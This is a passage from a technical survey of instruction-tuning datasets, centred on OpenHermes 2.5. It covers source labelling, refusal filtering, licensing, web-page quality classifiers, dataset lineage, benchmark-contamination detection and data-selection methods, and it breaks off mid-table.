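A source label on each record lets developers remove or study one part of the pool. *MAmmoTH2* (2024) reused OpenHermes 2.5 but removed the questions from TheoremQA, a set about applying theorems, because its model would be tested on them. Those questions had entered the pool through Platypus, one of its 16 sources. Platypus is itself a merger, so a label that only read "Platypus" would not have been enough to find them. This nesting is common, and *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenHermes 2.5 as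 its example of a family tree of datasets. Without labels, developers have to search for matching text and can't easily train with one source left out to measure its effect.

For the first version, Teknium also removed "OpenAI refusals, disclaimers, and 'As an AI' type examples." GPT-4's responses reflect OpenAI's decisions about what its models should decline, and a model that imitates those responses picks up the same decisions. A model trained without these examples will probably decline less often. Other developers have filtered their data similarly. For example, UltraChat 200k leaves out conversations in which the assistant says it has no emotions or opinions.

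A phrase such as "As an AI" can introduce either a refusal to help with a weapon or an honest statement that the model can't open a link. Deleting both kinds of response leaves fewer examples that state a model's limits. The disclaimers also affect how a model describes itself. In the sample conversation on the OpenHermes 2 card, the system message calls the model "conscious" and "sentient," and the model's reply repeats the claim. Training on GPT-4's usual disclaimers would have taught the model to deny this.

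The first card doesn't list the phrases Teknium searched for or give a count of how many entries this removed. The next two describe the filtering only as extensive. So if a model trained on the pool rarely refuses, a researcher can't tell how much of that is due to the filter and how much to sources that already contained few refusals.

The last step was to choose a chat template. With OpenHermes 2, Teknium adopted ChatML, partly because it worked with software written for OpenAI's models and partly to make the model follow system messages over many turns. Axolotl, a training program, converted the ShareGPT-style records to ChatML, so other developers can train on the same records with a different template. But anyone using the finished model needs to know which template it was trained with. Users had to copy the layout from the OpenHermes 2 model card until a Hugging Face employee added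 a machine-readable template a day after the card first appeared.

### Whether code data helped with other tasks

Teknium trained OpenHermes 2.5 as a continuation of OpenHermes 2 with more code data, and estimated that code made up 7% to 14% of the total dataset. The model card, *OpenHermes 2.5*, reports better results on several tests unrelated to programming.

| Benchmark | OpenHermes 2 | OpenHermes 2.5 | Change |
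|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 43.0 | 50.7 | +7.7 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 39.8 | 43.1 | +3.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 50.9 | 53.0 | +2.1 |
| GPT4All (seven tests, mostly common sense) | 72.7 | 73.1 | +0.4 |
| BigBench (18 mostly reasoning tasks) | 42.3 | 41.0 | −1.3 |

The HumanEval gain is the least surprising, but the test has only 164 problems. A gain of 7.7 points means the model solved about 13 more of them. Glaive, a company that helped pay for the work and supplied one of the code datasets, ran the test.

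The gains outside programming are less certain. The standard error on TruthfulQA is about 1.5 points for each model, so a 2.1-point difference could be due to chance, and the GPT4All gain is even smaller. The AGIEval gain depends partly on how the test is scored. It is 3.3 points using the table's averages, which adjust for the length of the answer options, but 2.1 points using the unadjusted scores also given in the cards.

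Two of the 18 BigBench tasks account for the whole decline. Scores fell from 38% to 21% on identifying the shape that a series of drawing commands produces, and from 38% to 28% on working out when someone could have gone somewhere, given their schedule for the day. Both drops are several times the standard error. The average of the other 16 tasks barely changed, so these results don't show that code data harmed reasoning in general. That explanation is even harder to accept because the drawing commands are a kind of code.

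Even the larger changes can't be attributed to code with any confidence. The pool also grew by about 100,000 entries, and nobody trained a comparison model with the same number of extra entries on other subjects. The original OpenHermes already had two code datasets, so the estimate of 7% to 14% doesn't show how much code Teknium added. Each version had only one published run, and another random seed might have given somewhat different scores. Teknium also said that the original plan was a coding model and the final version lost some coding ability in exchange for broader gains. This suggests that Teknium chose the mix after seeing test results, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is.

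A controlled ablation would start from the same 900,000 entries and add either code or an equal number of tokens on other subjects, with answers from the same teacher model. Several training runs on each dataset would show whether the difference was larger than chance variation. Without that comparison, Teknium's report is weak evidence for the effect, though it is a good reason to run the experiment.

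### Licenses and terms of use

The conditions attached to a dataset still apply after it is merged with others. Teknium could license the selection and arrangement of the records, but could not grant rights that belonged to someone else. The OpenHermes 2.5 model is labeled with the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but users can learn little from that label about the conditions on its training data.

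Mahari and colleagues examined this problem across 44 collections containing 1,858 datasets. At least eight of the collections were sources of OpenHermes or close relatives of those sources, including Airoboros, CAMEL, Evol-Instruct, GPTeacher and ShareGPT. Hugging Face listed no license for 69% of the datasets, a share that Mahari and colleagues reduced to 31% by checking the original papers and repositories. They also found that Hugging Face's labels were too permissive in 27% of cases, often because someone had mistaken the license on a project's code for one on its data.

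When a dataset had several licenses, they applied the strictest condition on each point. Under this rule, one source limited to noncommercial use restricts an entire merged pool until someone removes that source. The rule can't resolve every conflict. For example, a pool can't satisfy two different share-alike licenses at once.

OpenAI's terms matter more for OpenHermes, because GPT-4 wrote most of it. Mahari and colleagues treat the ban on developing competing models as a contract, not a license. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so someone who downloads the pool without having used OpenAI's service may not be bound. Mahari and colleagues still count such data as noncommercial, but acknowledge that this is disputed. They also note that OpenAI might bring other claims, such as unfair competition.

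Later audits found that license conditions also get lost when datasets and models are reused. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that restrictive terms were replaced with permissive ones in 35.5% of the links they traced from a model to an application. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of datasets with permissive labels lacked the full license text those licenses require. Even when a dataset included all the required documents, only about 28% of the models trained on it kept its copyright notice. Owners who left out a file may not object to reuse and can easily add it, but until they do, someone who merges 16 datasets may have no notices to pass on.

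### Later Hermes data and SmolTalk

Nous Research trained *Hermes 2 Pro* on an updated and cleaned version of OpenHermes 2.5. It also added examples of function calling, in which a model writes a request for another program to carry out, and of answers in JSON, a structured format that software can read.

The developers made larger changes for Hermes 3. Between March and August 2024, they combined existing datasets with new examples in areas where earlier Hermes models had been weak, including code, math, role-play and agent tasks, according to the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024). They generated many of the new prompts with methods based on Evol-Instruct, because they thought general instructions contained too many arbitrary everyday questions. The resulting dataset had about 390 million tokens, compared with about 350 million in OpenHermes 2.5 (estimated from Xia and colleagues' average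 of 354 tokens per entry), so the content changed more than the size.

Other developers kept using the older pool. For *SmolLM2* (2025), a family of small models, Hugging Face's researchers found that a model trained on OpenHermes 2.5 alone performed worse than competitors' finished assistants. They built SmolTalk to close the gap and included OpenHermes in it. SmolTalk has 1.1 million examples, according to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), and about 100,000 of them, or roughly 9%, come from OpenHermes. Another 50,000 come directly from MetaMath, which was also a source for OpenHermes, so some questions could appear twice.

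*Large Language Models to Diffusion Finetuning* (2025) used the OpenHermes portion of SmolTalk, along with several others, to train a different kind of text generator. According to OpenRouter's *OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* (2023), however, no provider on that service has offered the original model since May 2025.

### A filter for web pages

OpenHermes has also influenced pretraining, the original training of base models. Shen and colleagues included it in the last part of their model's pretraining. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used it to choose which web pages to train a model on.

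DataComp-LM trained a simple classifier to tell good text from ordinary web text. The examples of good text were 100,000 entries from OpenHermes 2.5 and about as many questions from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its highest-rated answer. The examples of ordinary text were 200,000 random web pages that had already passed basic checks for spam and repetition.

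The classifier, fastText, learns a list of numbers (a vector) for each word and each pair of neighboring words. To score a page, it averages these vectors and converts the result to a probability:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{page}) = \sigma\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i + b\right)$$

Here v_i is the vector for the i-th word or pair, n is the number of words and pairs, w and b are learned weights, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The method is fast enough to run on billions of pages, but it uses only the wording and can't check whether a page is accurate.

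Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of pages and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. They then repeated the process with more traditional examples of good text. CORE is the average score over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Examples of good text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
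| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

This comparison is much better controlled than the code one, since the number of examples, model size and training settings stayed the same. But it doesn't show how much OpenHermes contributed on its own, because ELI5 was always included with it.

Because OpenHermes is full of academic questions, the classifier might favor pages that contain the test questions. Li and colleagues looked for overlaps with MMLU in the filtered pages, removed them and trained again. The score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 in this longer training run, so leaked MMLU questions don't seem to explain the gain. The filter may still favor pages written like exam questions and answers, which could help on tests in that style.

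Other developers have adopted the approach for their own pretraining data. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the same classifier alongside a second one, and *MiniCPM4* (2025) included OpenHermes and ELI5 among its examples of good text. Text that GPT-4 wrote for chatbots in 2023 has therefore helped determine which human-written pages later base models are trained on.

The classifier's score is not a general measure of quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reproduced the setup and pointed out that the random web pages used as low-quality examples in training include a lot of well-formed text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the good examples are mostly instructions and answers to questions, not prose like that in books or encyclopedias. A well-written short story could score poorly because it doesn't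 read like an answer to a question.

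## Finding duplicates, shared sources and leaked test questions

Merged pools often contain the same material more than once, because their sources copied from each other or from the same earlier dataset. Developers rarely intend this and may not notice it, since the copies can have different names or formats. Repeated records give their content more weight in training. Benchmark questions can make the model look better than it is even if they appear only once.

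Suppose dataset A has 100,000 records, and dataset B contains copies of all of them plus 100,000 others. A developer who merges A and B without removing duplicates gets 300,000 records, of which 200,000 come from A. A's share is then 67%, up from 50% in B alone, and the model trains on each of A's examples twice in every pass through the data. Developers sometimes repeat good data on purpose, but this repetition is accidental, and any mistakes in A's responses also count twice in the loss.

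### Rebuilding the family tree

To avoid such overlaps, a developer needs to know a dataset's lineage, the earlier datasets its builders drew on. In *Tracing the Roots* (April 2026), Li and colleagues used language-model agents to reconstruct lineages from documentation. They started with 83 popular datasets for general tasks, math, code and science, including OpenHermes 2.5, Alpaca, Dolly and the Tülu 3 mixture.

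For each dataset, an agent read the description on Hugging Face and looked for links to papers, code and blog posts, which other agents fetched and summarized. More agents listed the datasets that the builders had used, leaving out any they had only mentioned or tested on. They recorded how the builders had used each source, such as by copying it or by having a new teacher model answer its questions. They also recorded the supporting evidence and a confidence rating. A final agent matched informal names to Hugging Face listings and deleted impossible links between datasets, such as a source newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. People reviewed the low-confidence links. The agents then repeated the process for every source they had found, stopping at datasets that had no recorded sources or dated from before 2020.

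This produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. The paper's example, OpenHermes 2.5, has 19 direct sources in the graph, compared with the 16 listed in the previous section. The graph lists CAMEL's biology, chemistry and physics questions as separate datasets, which probably explains part of the difference.

Math datasets in the graph had an average depth of 2.92 steps, compared with 1.05 for general datasets, because developers keep reworking the same few collections. Nineteen datasets drew directly on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 14 on GSM8K. Both collections have training and test sets, so a developer who copies from the test set leaks its questions into the new dataset.

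Hidden overlap may be getting more common. The graph includes 41 general datasets from 2024 with no recorded sources, but only 5 from 2025. Over the same period, the number of new math datasets built on earlier ones rose from 18 to 33. But Li and colleagues chose their starting datasets partly by downloads and citations, which take time to accumulate, so they may have missed some recent original work. The graph also omits any source that a dataset's builders never mentioned.

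### Repeated records

Li and colleagues checked for repeated records where two paths in the graph led back to the same source. Seventeen of the 83 datasets had redundancy rates above 1%. The highest rates were 46.48% for open-instruct-v1 and 27.96% for opc-sft-stage2, a code dataset.

Fast-Math-R1-SFT draws on both OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, which already included material from OpenR1-Math-220k. The redundancy rate was 5.30%.

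The explanation for open-instruct-v1 is less convincing. Li and colleagues point out that it includes both the Self-Instruct data and Alpaca, which they trace to Self-Instruct. But Alpaca took only 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct, too few to explain repeats in nearly half of a large dataset, so most of the copies must have come from somewhere else.

Two records count as duplicates in these rates only if their instruction, input and output all match exactly. The rates therefore exclude reworded copies and cases where two teacher models gave different answers to the same question. The true overlap in prompts could be much higher, especially among math datasets. However, the OpenThoughts experiments showed that repeated prompts with different answers aren't always a waste.

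### How test questions spread

Leaked test questions spread in the same ways. Li and colleagues report contamination in 19 datasets, but their detailed results list 19 dataset-benchmark pairs, which cover only 15 different datasets. The table shows ten of these pairs, with the percentage of each benchmark's questions that appeared in the training data.

| Benchmark | Training dataset | Questions found | Share |
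|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | 4,265 of 4,406 | 96.80% |
| | DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset | 3,502 | 79.48% |
| | Big-Math-RL-Verified | 2,554 | 57.97% |
| | Caco-1.3M | 1,672 | 37.95% |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | Open-Platypus | 564 of 799 | 70.59% |
| | OpenHermes 2.5 | 498 | 62.33% |
| | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 371 | 46.43% |
| SciBench (college science) | Open-Platypus | 526 of 690 | 76.23% |
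| | OpenHermes 2.5 | 456 | 66.09% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | UltraFeedback | 811 of 817 | 99.27% |

Omni-MATH entered Caco-1.3M indirectly, through DeepScaleR and Big-Math, which both include it. If each of the 1,672 leaked questions appears once, they make up about 0.13% of Caco's records, so someone reading a random sample would probably not notice them.

OpenHermes's SciBench and TheoremQA questions came from Platypus, so scores on either benchmark are hard to trust for a model trained on the full OpenHermes pool. In the graph, AM-Thinking's TheoremQA questions also trace back through OpenHermes.

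A path in the graph shows only where questions could have spread. One path leads from OpenHermes to the dataset DeepMath-103K, but Li and colleagues list no TheoremQA matches there. Someone may have removed or rewritten the questions along the way. Developers can use lineage to decide where to look, but they still have to search the text for leaked questions.

A benchmark can leak into training data even if it regularly adds new questions. LiveCodeBench adds them so that developers can test models on problems newer than their training data. But when Li and colleagues checked 101 LiveCodeBench problems, they found 89 in DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset, because its builders had included a version of the benchmark.

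### A dataset built from original sources

Li and colleagues also used the graph to build a dataset with less hidden repetition. They began with the 212 datasets that had no recorded sources, then dropped those that covered niche subjects, weren't in question-and-answer form, or hadn't been used by any other dataset. This left 31 datasets with about 8.7 million records. After removing non-English text, very long or short records, and exact and near duplicates, they had 570,000 prompts.

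To measure diversity, they converted each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the Vendi Score:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Here the λ values are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between every pair of prompts, with each entry divided by the number of prompts. The score is an effective count of different prompts. Four prompts made up of two pairs of duplicates, with zero similarity between the pairs, would score 2.

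The new dataset scored 452.4, compared with 437.8 for OpenHermes 2.5, 375.8 for the Tülu 3 mixture and 133.3 for OpenThoughts3. It also came first on a simpler measure, the average distance of prompts from the center of the dataset, scoring 0.639 compared with 0.627 for OpenHermes.

The lead over OpenHermes is small, and the paper doesn't report training a model on the new dataset. A high diversity score isn't necessary for good results. OpenThoughts3 covers a narrow range of subjects and scored far lower, yet Guha and colleagues got large gains from training on it.

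The 31 datasets are also less original than their place in the graph suggests. One is GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, which uses prompts from Alpaca. Another contains AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, including the 2024 problems that many developers use as a benchmark. The paper describes steps for removing duplicates but no check for test questions.

### Four ways to find a copy

Exact matching takes the least computation. Software turns each record into a hash and treats records with the same hash as copies. This produces almost no false alarms, but it misses copies that differ by even a comma. Developers can catch more copies by standardizing capital letters, spacing and punctuation before hashing.

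N-gram matching takes more compute, but it can find a test question pasted into a longer message because it looks for shared runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Paraphrasing or translation breaks up these runs, and a question with fewer than n words can't match. To remove near duplicates from a large pool, developers often use MinHash, which uses a small sample of hashes to estimate how much two records' n-grams overlap. Li and colleagues used it to make their 570,000-prompt dataset.

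Leak rates from n-gram searches are hard to compare between studies. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that two well-known audits, one of GPT-3's training data and one of the web collection C4, used different values of n and cleaned the text differently.

N-gram matching is still used despite its limits. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open model family, reports searching all the training data for 8-grams from benchmarks and removing 88,625 documents. About two thirds came from four datasets, including the public instruction-style data. The paper acknowledges that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

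Embedding similarity can find some reworded duplicates, since texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, but it also flags texts that merely share a topic. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search of the Tülu 3 mixture for questions from CyberMetric-500, a cybersecurity test. Exact and n-gram matching found none. Embedding similarity flagged 28% of the test's questions, but 0.6% remained after a language model checked the matches. In Alpaca, the same check cut the share from 33.2% to 2.2%.

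Having a language model compare each training prompt with each test question takes more computation than the other options. A million prompts and 10,000 test questions would make ten billion pairs, so developers first pick out likely matches with methods that need less computation.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) measured how much each detection step adds. The developers took questions from GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and altered them in 13 ways, such as adding typos, deleting words or translating them. They mixed these with unrelated questions on similar subjects, then set the n-gram and embedding thresholds high enough to avoid false alarms. On Terminal-Bench, n-gram overlap found 26.3% of the altered questions, embedding similarity found 61.2% and a language model found 87.5%. On GPQA, whose short questions have less distinctive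 wording, embedding similarity found 47.4% and the language model 79.1%. Across both tests, the language model wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions.

The table gives the percentage of altered questions that at least one of the three methods found.

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Placed among other questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
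| Paraphrased | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translated | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Cut down to its middle part | 82.6 | 63.1 |
| Made more general | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted | 67.1 | 55.3 |

Some of the missed questions had changed so much that they no longer identified the original, so missing them may do little harm.

In NVIDIA's actual training data, the combined method removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the total. The removed examples matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks checked, including a quarter of the problems in MATH-500. Some of the training copies of those problems were in Chinese and asked for something calculated from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, so an n-gram search would have missed them. But the language model checked only the most likely matches for each test question, so any leak that the less compute-intensive methods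 ranked too low stayed in the data. The search also covered only prompts, so it could not find test material that appeared only in a response.

### Tülu 3's rule

Lambert and colleagues tried exact, n-gram and embedding matching for Tülu 3, and found n-gram matching the most useful. With embeddings, they had trouble telling paraphrases from questions that were merely similar. N-gram matching also caught some altered questions, such as math problems in which only the numbers had changed.

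They compared only users' messages, because developers often replace the responses in a dataset. Their rule has three levels:

1. A token in a test question counts as matched if it belongs to a run of eight tokens that also appears in the training prompt.
2. A test question overlaps with a training prompt if more than 50% of its tokens match that prompt.
3. A training dataset is contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark.

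For example, if a 20-token test question shares a run of 12 tokens with a training prompt, all 12 tokens count as matched. That is 60% of the question, so the two count as overlapping. If they share only two separate runs of seven tokens, none of those tokens count, even though they make up 70% of the question.

Lambert and colleagues used one group of benchmarks to guide development and set aside another for a final check. They dropped any dataset contaminated with questions from the final group. They dropped a dataset contaminated with questions from the development group only if doing so did little harm to the model's scores. Otherwise, they removed just the matching examples.

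The table shows some of the overlaps they found in public datasets.

| Public dataset | Share of benchmark questions that overlap |
|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval 46.5%, HumanEval 17.7%, MMLU 10.3%, GSM8K 8.9% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval 19.2%, TruthfulQA 19.1% |
| OpenAssistant 2 | AlpacaEval 18.3% |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval 70.7% |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH 30.7% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH 18.2% |
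| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | Do-Anything-Now 54.0% |

Prompts written by people can also contain test questions. People who want to compare chatbots may paste in questions from a benchmark. The Do-Anything-Now benchmark tests whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety rules. Such prompts circulate widely online, so they may have entered the benchmark and the chat logs separately.

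The ShareGPT result also casts doubt on the high AlpacaEval score in the first section, because the model trained on ShareGPT had probably seen some of the test's prompts. This may have helped it less than a leaked math problem would, since AlpacaEval has no fixed answers to memorize.

A few leaked questions can produce many matching examples. Lambert and colleagues removed roughly 3,900 examples (3.5%) from Evol CodeAlpaca because they overlapped with about 116 HumanEval problems, an average of more than 30 examples per problem. Some are probably rewritten versions of the same task, but others may be different tasks that share standard wording.

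Decontamination removed 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations and 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR. Scores fell slightly after rounds of decontamination. The earlier scores may have been inflated, but the removed examples could also have taught something useful, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

### How much leaks raise scores

In 2023, Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and others found that paraphrased test questions could get past n-gram searches and still raise scores. But leaked questions don't always help, because a model can memorize a test question without using that memory to answer it, as Magar and Schwartz showed (described in *Excess Separability*).

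Training repeatedly on test questions can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 42.5 on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples from OpenThoughts3. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks, its average was 53.3, and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 21.7 to 40.0. Training on all 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2, so the leaked questions produced more than half of that gain with a tiny fraction of the data. However, they made up about 27% of the contaminated set, a far higher share than in an accidental leak like Caco's.

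Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied more realistic leaks. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for what they call semantic duplicates, which are examples that pose the same task as a test question or a broader one, or that supply the idea needed to solve it. They searched all of the data used after pretraining and 1% of the pretraining data, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them.

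They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 75.9% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard methods would have removed very few of the duplicate pairs. For CodeForces, the best single method caught 6.5% of the pairs, and all the methods together caught 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods together caught 0.6%.

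The MBPP finding is less alarming than it sounds. One of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, a routine task that any large collection of code is likely to include, and seeing such examples is part of learning to program. Some matches could also be false, because the search considered up to 100 candidates per problem from each of five datasets, and in a hand check the language model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs to reduce such errors.

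They also found that one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the leak.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's questions and testing it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the copies were exact or reworded. Training on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates made almost no difference.

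Training on exact copies of MBPP questions raised scores by 17 points on those questions and 9 on the others. Training on reworded copies raised scores by 2 points on the questions that had been reworded and 7 on the others. Memorization would have helped more with the questions the model had seen, so the gain from reworded copies probably came from something else, such as practice with that style of problem.

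Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that semantic duplicates naturally make up about 4 in 10,000 training examples. When they added reworded MuSR questions at that rate, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on other MuSR questions. They had found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows how much a small leak could raise scores but doesn't show that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was inflated.

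Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't rise, which suggests that the models had learned something specific to each test. This evidence is weak for MuSR because the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored only 28%, when random guessing would score about 24%.

These results suggest that deleting every matching question may not make a test fair again, because other questions from the same benchmark can also raise the score. For their final group of benchmarks, Lambert and colleagues used a stricter rule and dropped the whole contaminated dataset. This offers better protection, but it still depends on an 8-gram search to find the contaminated datasets.

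## Judging quality and selecting a subset

Even after removing duplicates and leaked questions, a developer may have more data than is worth training on, and some responses will be wrong or unhelpful. Data selection means choosing a subset of a pool by a rule or score. Many researchers took up the idea after a 2023 experiment suggested that 1,000 good examples could be enough.

### The case for a small dataset

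In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites: highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, how-to articles from wikiHow, and stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

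"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes and tests the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it only which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's training data, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Alpaca's dataset has 52 times as many examples as LIMA's but only about five times as many response tokens, because its responses average 65 tokens and LIMA's average nearly 700.

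In smaller experiments, ChatGPT graded a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no clear difference. But a few examples of a missing skill helped a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's data, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

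These tests measured how helpful an answer seemed, a judgment that style strongly affects, as Gudibande and colleagues found with imitation models. None of the tests systematically covered math or code, where later results were less favorable to tiny datasets. *OpenDataArena* divided each dataset's gain in score by its number of examples. LIMA and LIMO, a similarly small math dataset, were among the most efficient by this measure, but models trained on them scored lower than models trained on good larger datasets. LIMO even lowered the math score of Llama-3.1-8B.

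*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. Three people compared 13-billion-parameter models trained on the filtered and full data. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered data won on 63 of 160 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

The gain was largely in open-ended answers. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9 with 9,000 random examples, 38.8 with the filtered ones and 40.9 with the full dataset. The filter therefore chose better examples than random selection did, but the discarded ones still helped on this test. On HumanEval, the model trained on the filtered data solved only about one more of the 164 problems than the model trained on the full dataset.

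Deita, introduced in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023), selects examples for their complexity and their difference from those already chosen, as well as for the quality of the response. Its developers used ChatGPT's ratings to train cheaper models that could score a whole pool. They then went through the examples one at a time, adding each only if it differed enough from those already selected. Models trained on the resulting subset matched or beat open models trained on ten times as much data.

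### How the other scores work

A judge such as ChatGPT rates a response without regard to what the model in training already knows. Instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, uses that model's own probabilities instead. It is the model's average loss on the response with the prompt, divided by its average loss on the same response without the prompt:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{average loss on the response, given the prompt}}{\text{average loss on the response alone}}$$

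In the example from the first section, a model asked whether the moon or the sun is bigger gave the four tokens of "The sun." probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for an average loss of 0.28. Without the question, it might give them 0.05, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, for an average loss of 1.30. The IFD is 0.28/1.30, or about 0.22, so the question made the answer much easier to predict. If another response had an average loss of 1.8 with its prompt and 2.0 without it, its IFD would be 0.9.

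Selection by IFD keeps the examples with the highest scores, on the theory that the model has most to learn from responses that the prompt does little to help it predict. The method first trains the model briefly on a small, varied sample so that it learns the format, then uses it to score the pool. A response unrelated to its prompt would also score about 1, because the prompt wouldn't help the model predict it, so the score alone can't distinguish a difficult request from a bad answer.

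LESS chooses examples for a particular purpose, such as answering questions in several languages. The developer supplies a few examples of the target task. For each of these, and for every example in the pool, software calculates a gradient, which shows how training on that example would change the model's weights. If two gradients point the same way, training on one example should also reduce the loss on the other. The score for pool example x and target example v is essentially

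$$\text{score}(x,v) = \sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(g_i(x),\, g_i(v)\big)$$

Here g_i is the gradient at the i-th saved stage of a short training run (for x, adjusted for the training method), and η_i is the learning rate at that stage. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The method compresses the gradients to save space, but calculating them still takes a forward and a backward pass through the model for every example in the pool.

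Diversity methods assess the chosen set as a whole. DiverseEvol repeatedly picks the examples whose embeddings are farthest from those already selected, then retrains the model and updates the embeddings. ZIP selects examples that compress poorly as a set, since repetitive text compresses well. A simpler approach is to cluster similar examples and take some from each cluster. Random sampling also preserves much of a pool's variety, along with any imbalance.

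### Tests on small pools

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested AlpaGasus's ratings, IFD, Deita and a rule that took the longest responses. They trained LLaMA-7B on selections from Alpaca, Dolly, an Evol-Instruct set and part of FLAN, and on random samples of the same size. On AlpacaEval, only Deita consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank as the selections grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples.

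A pilot test at one size could also be misleading. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Results depended on the benchmark too. AlpacaEval and IFEval scores were weakly related for small selections and almost negatively related for larger ones. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognize the answer that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset worked better than any selection.

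Selection sometimes cost more than it could save. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that training on all of Alpaca cost $15.60 in rented computing. Scoring the dataset cost $111 with IFD and $34 with Deita. ChatGPT's ratings for AlpaGasus cost about $13, nearly as much as training on everything.

### Six methods and five random draws

Xia and colleagues (2024) extended these tests to OpenHermes 2.5 and the English part of WildChat. They left out AlpaGasus and Deita because scoring such large pools with an outside model would cost too much. They tested LESS, IFD, DiverseEvol and ZIP. They also tested SelectIT, which has the model rate each example from 1 to 5 and favors high ratings given with confidence, and a cross-entropy method, which selects the examples with the highest loss.

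Each method selected 10,000 examples from each pool. Xia and colleagues also drew five random sets of the same size. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on every set for three passes. The table gives average scores on BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval. IFEval counts twice because it has both a strict score and a looser one that allows small formatting differences.

| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama3 |
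|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.90 | 43.24 | 52.90 | 43.24 |
| Worst random draw | 57.04 | 51.64 | 58.52 | 52.79 |
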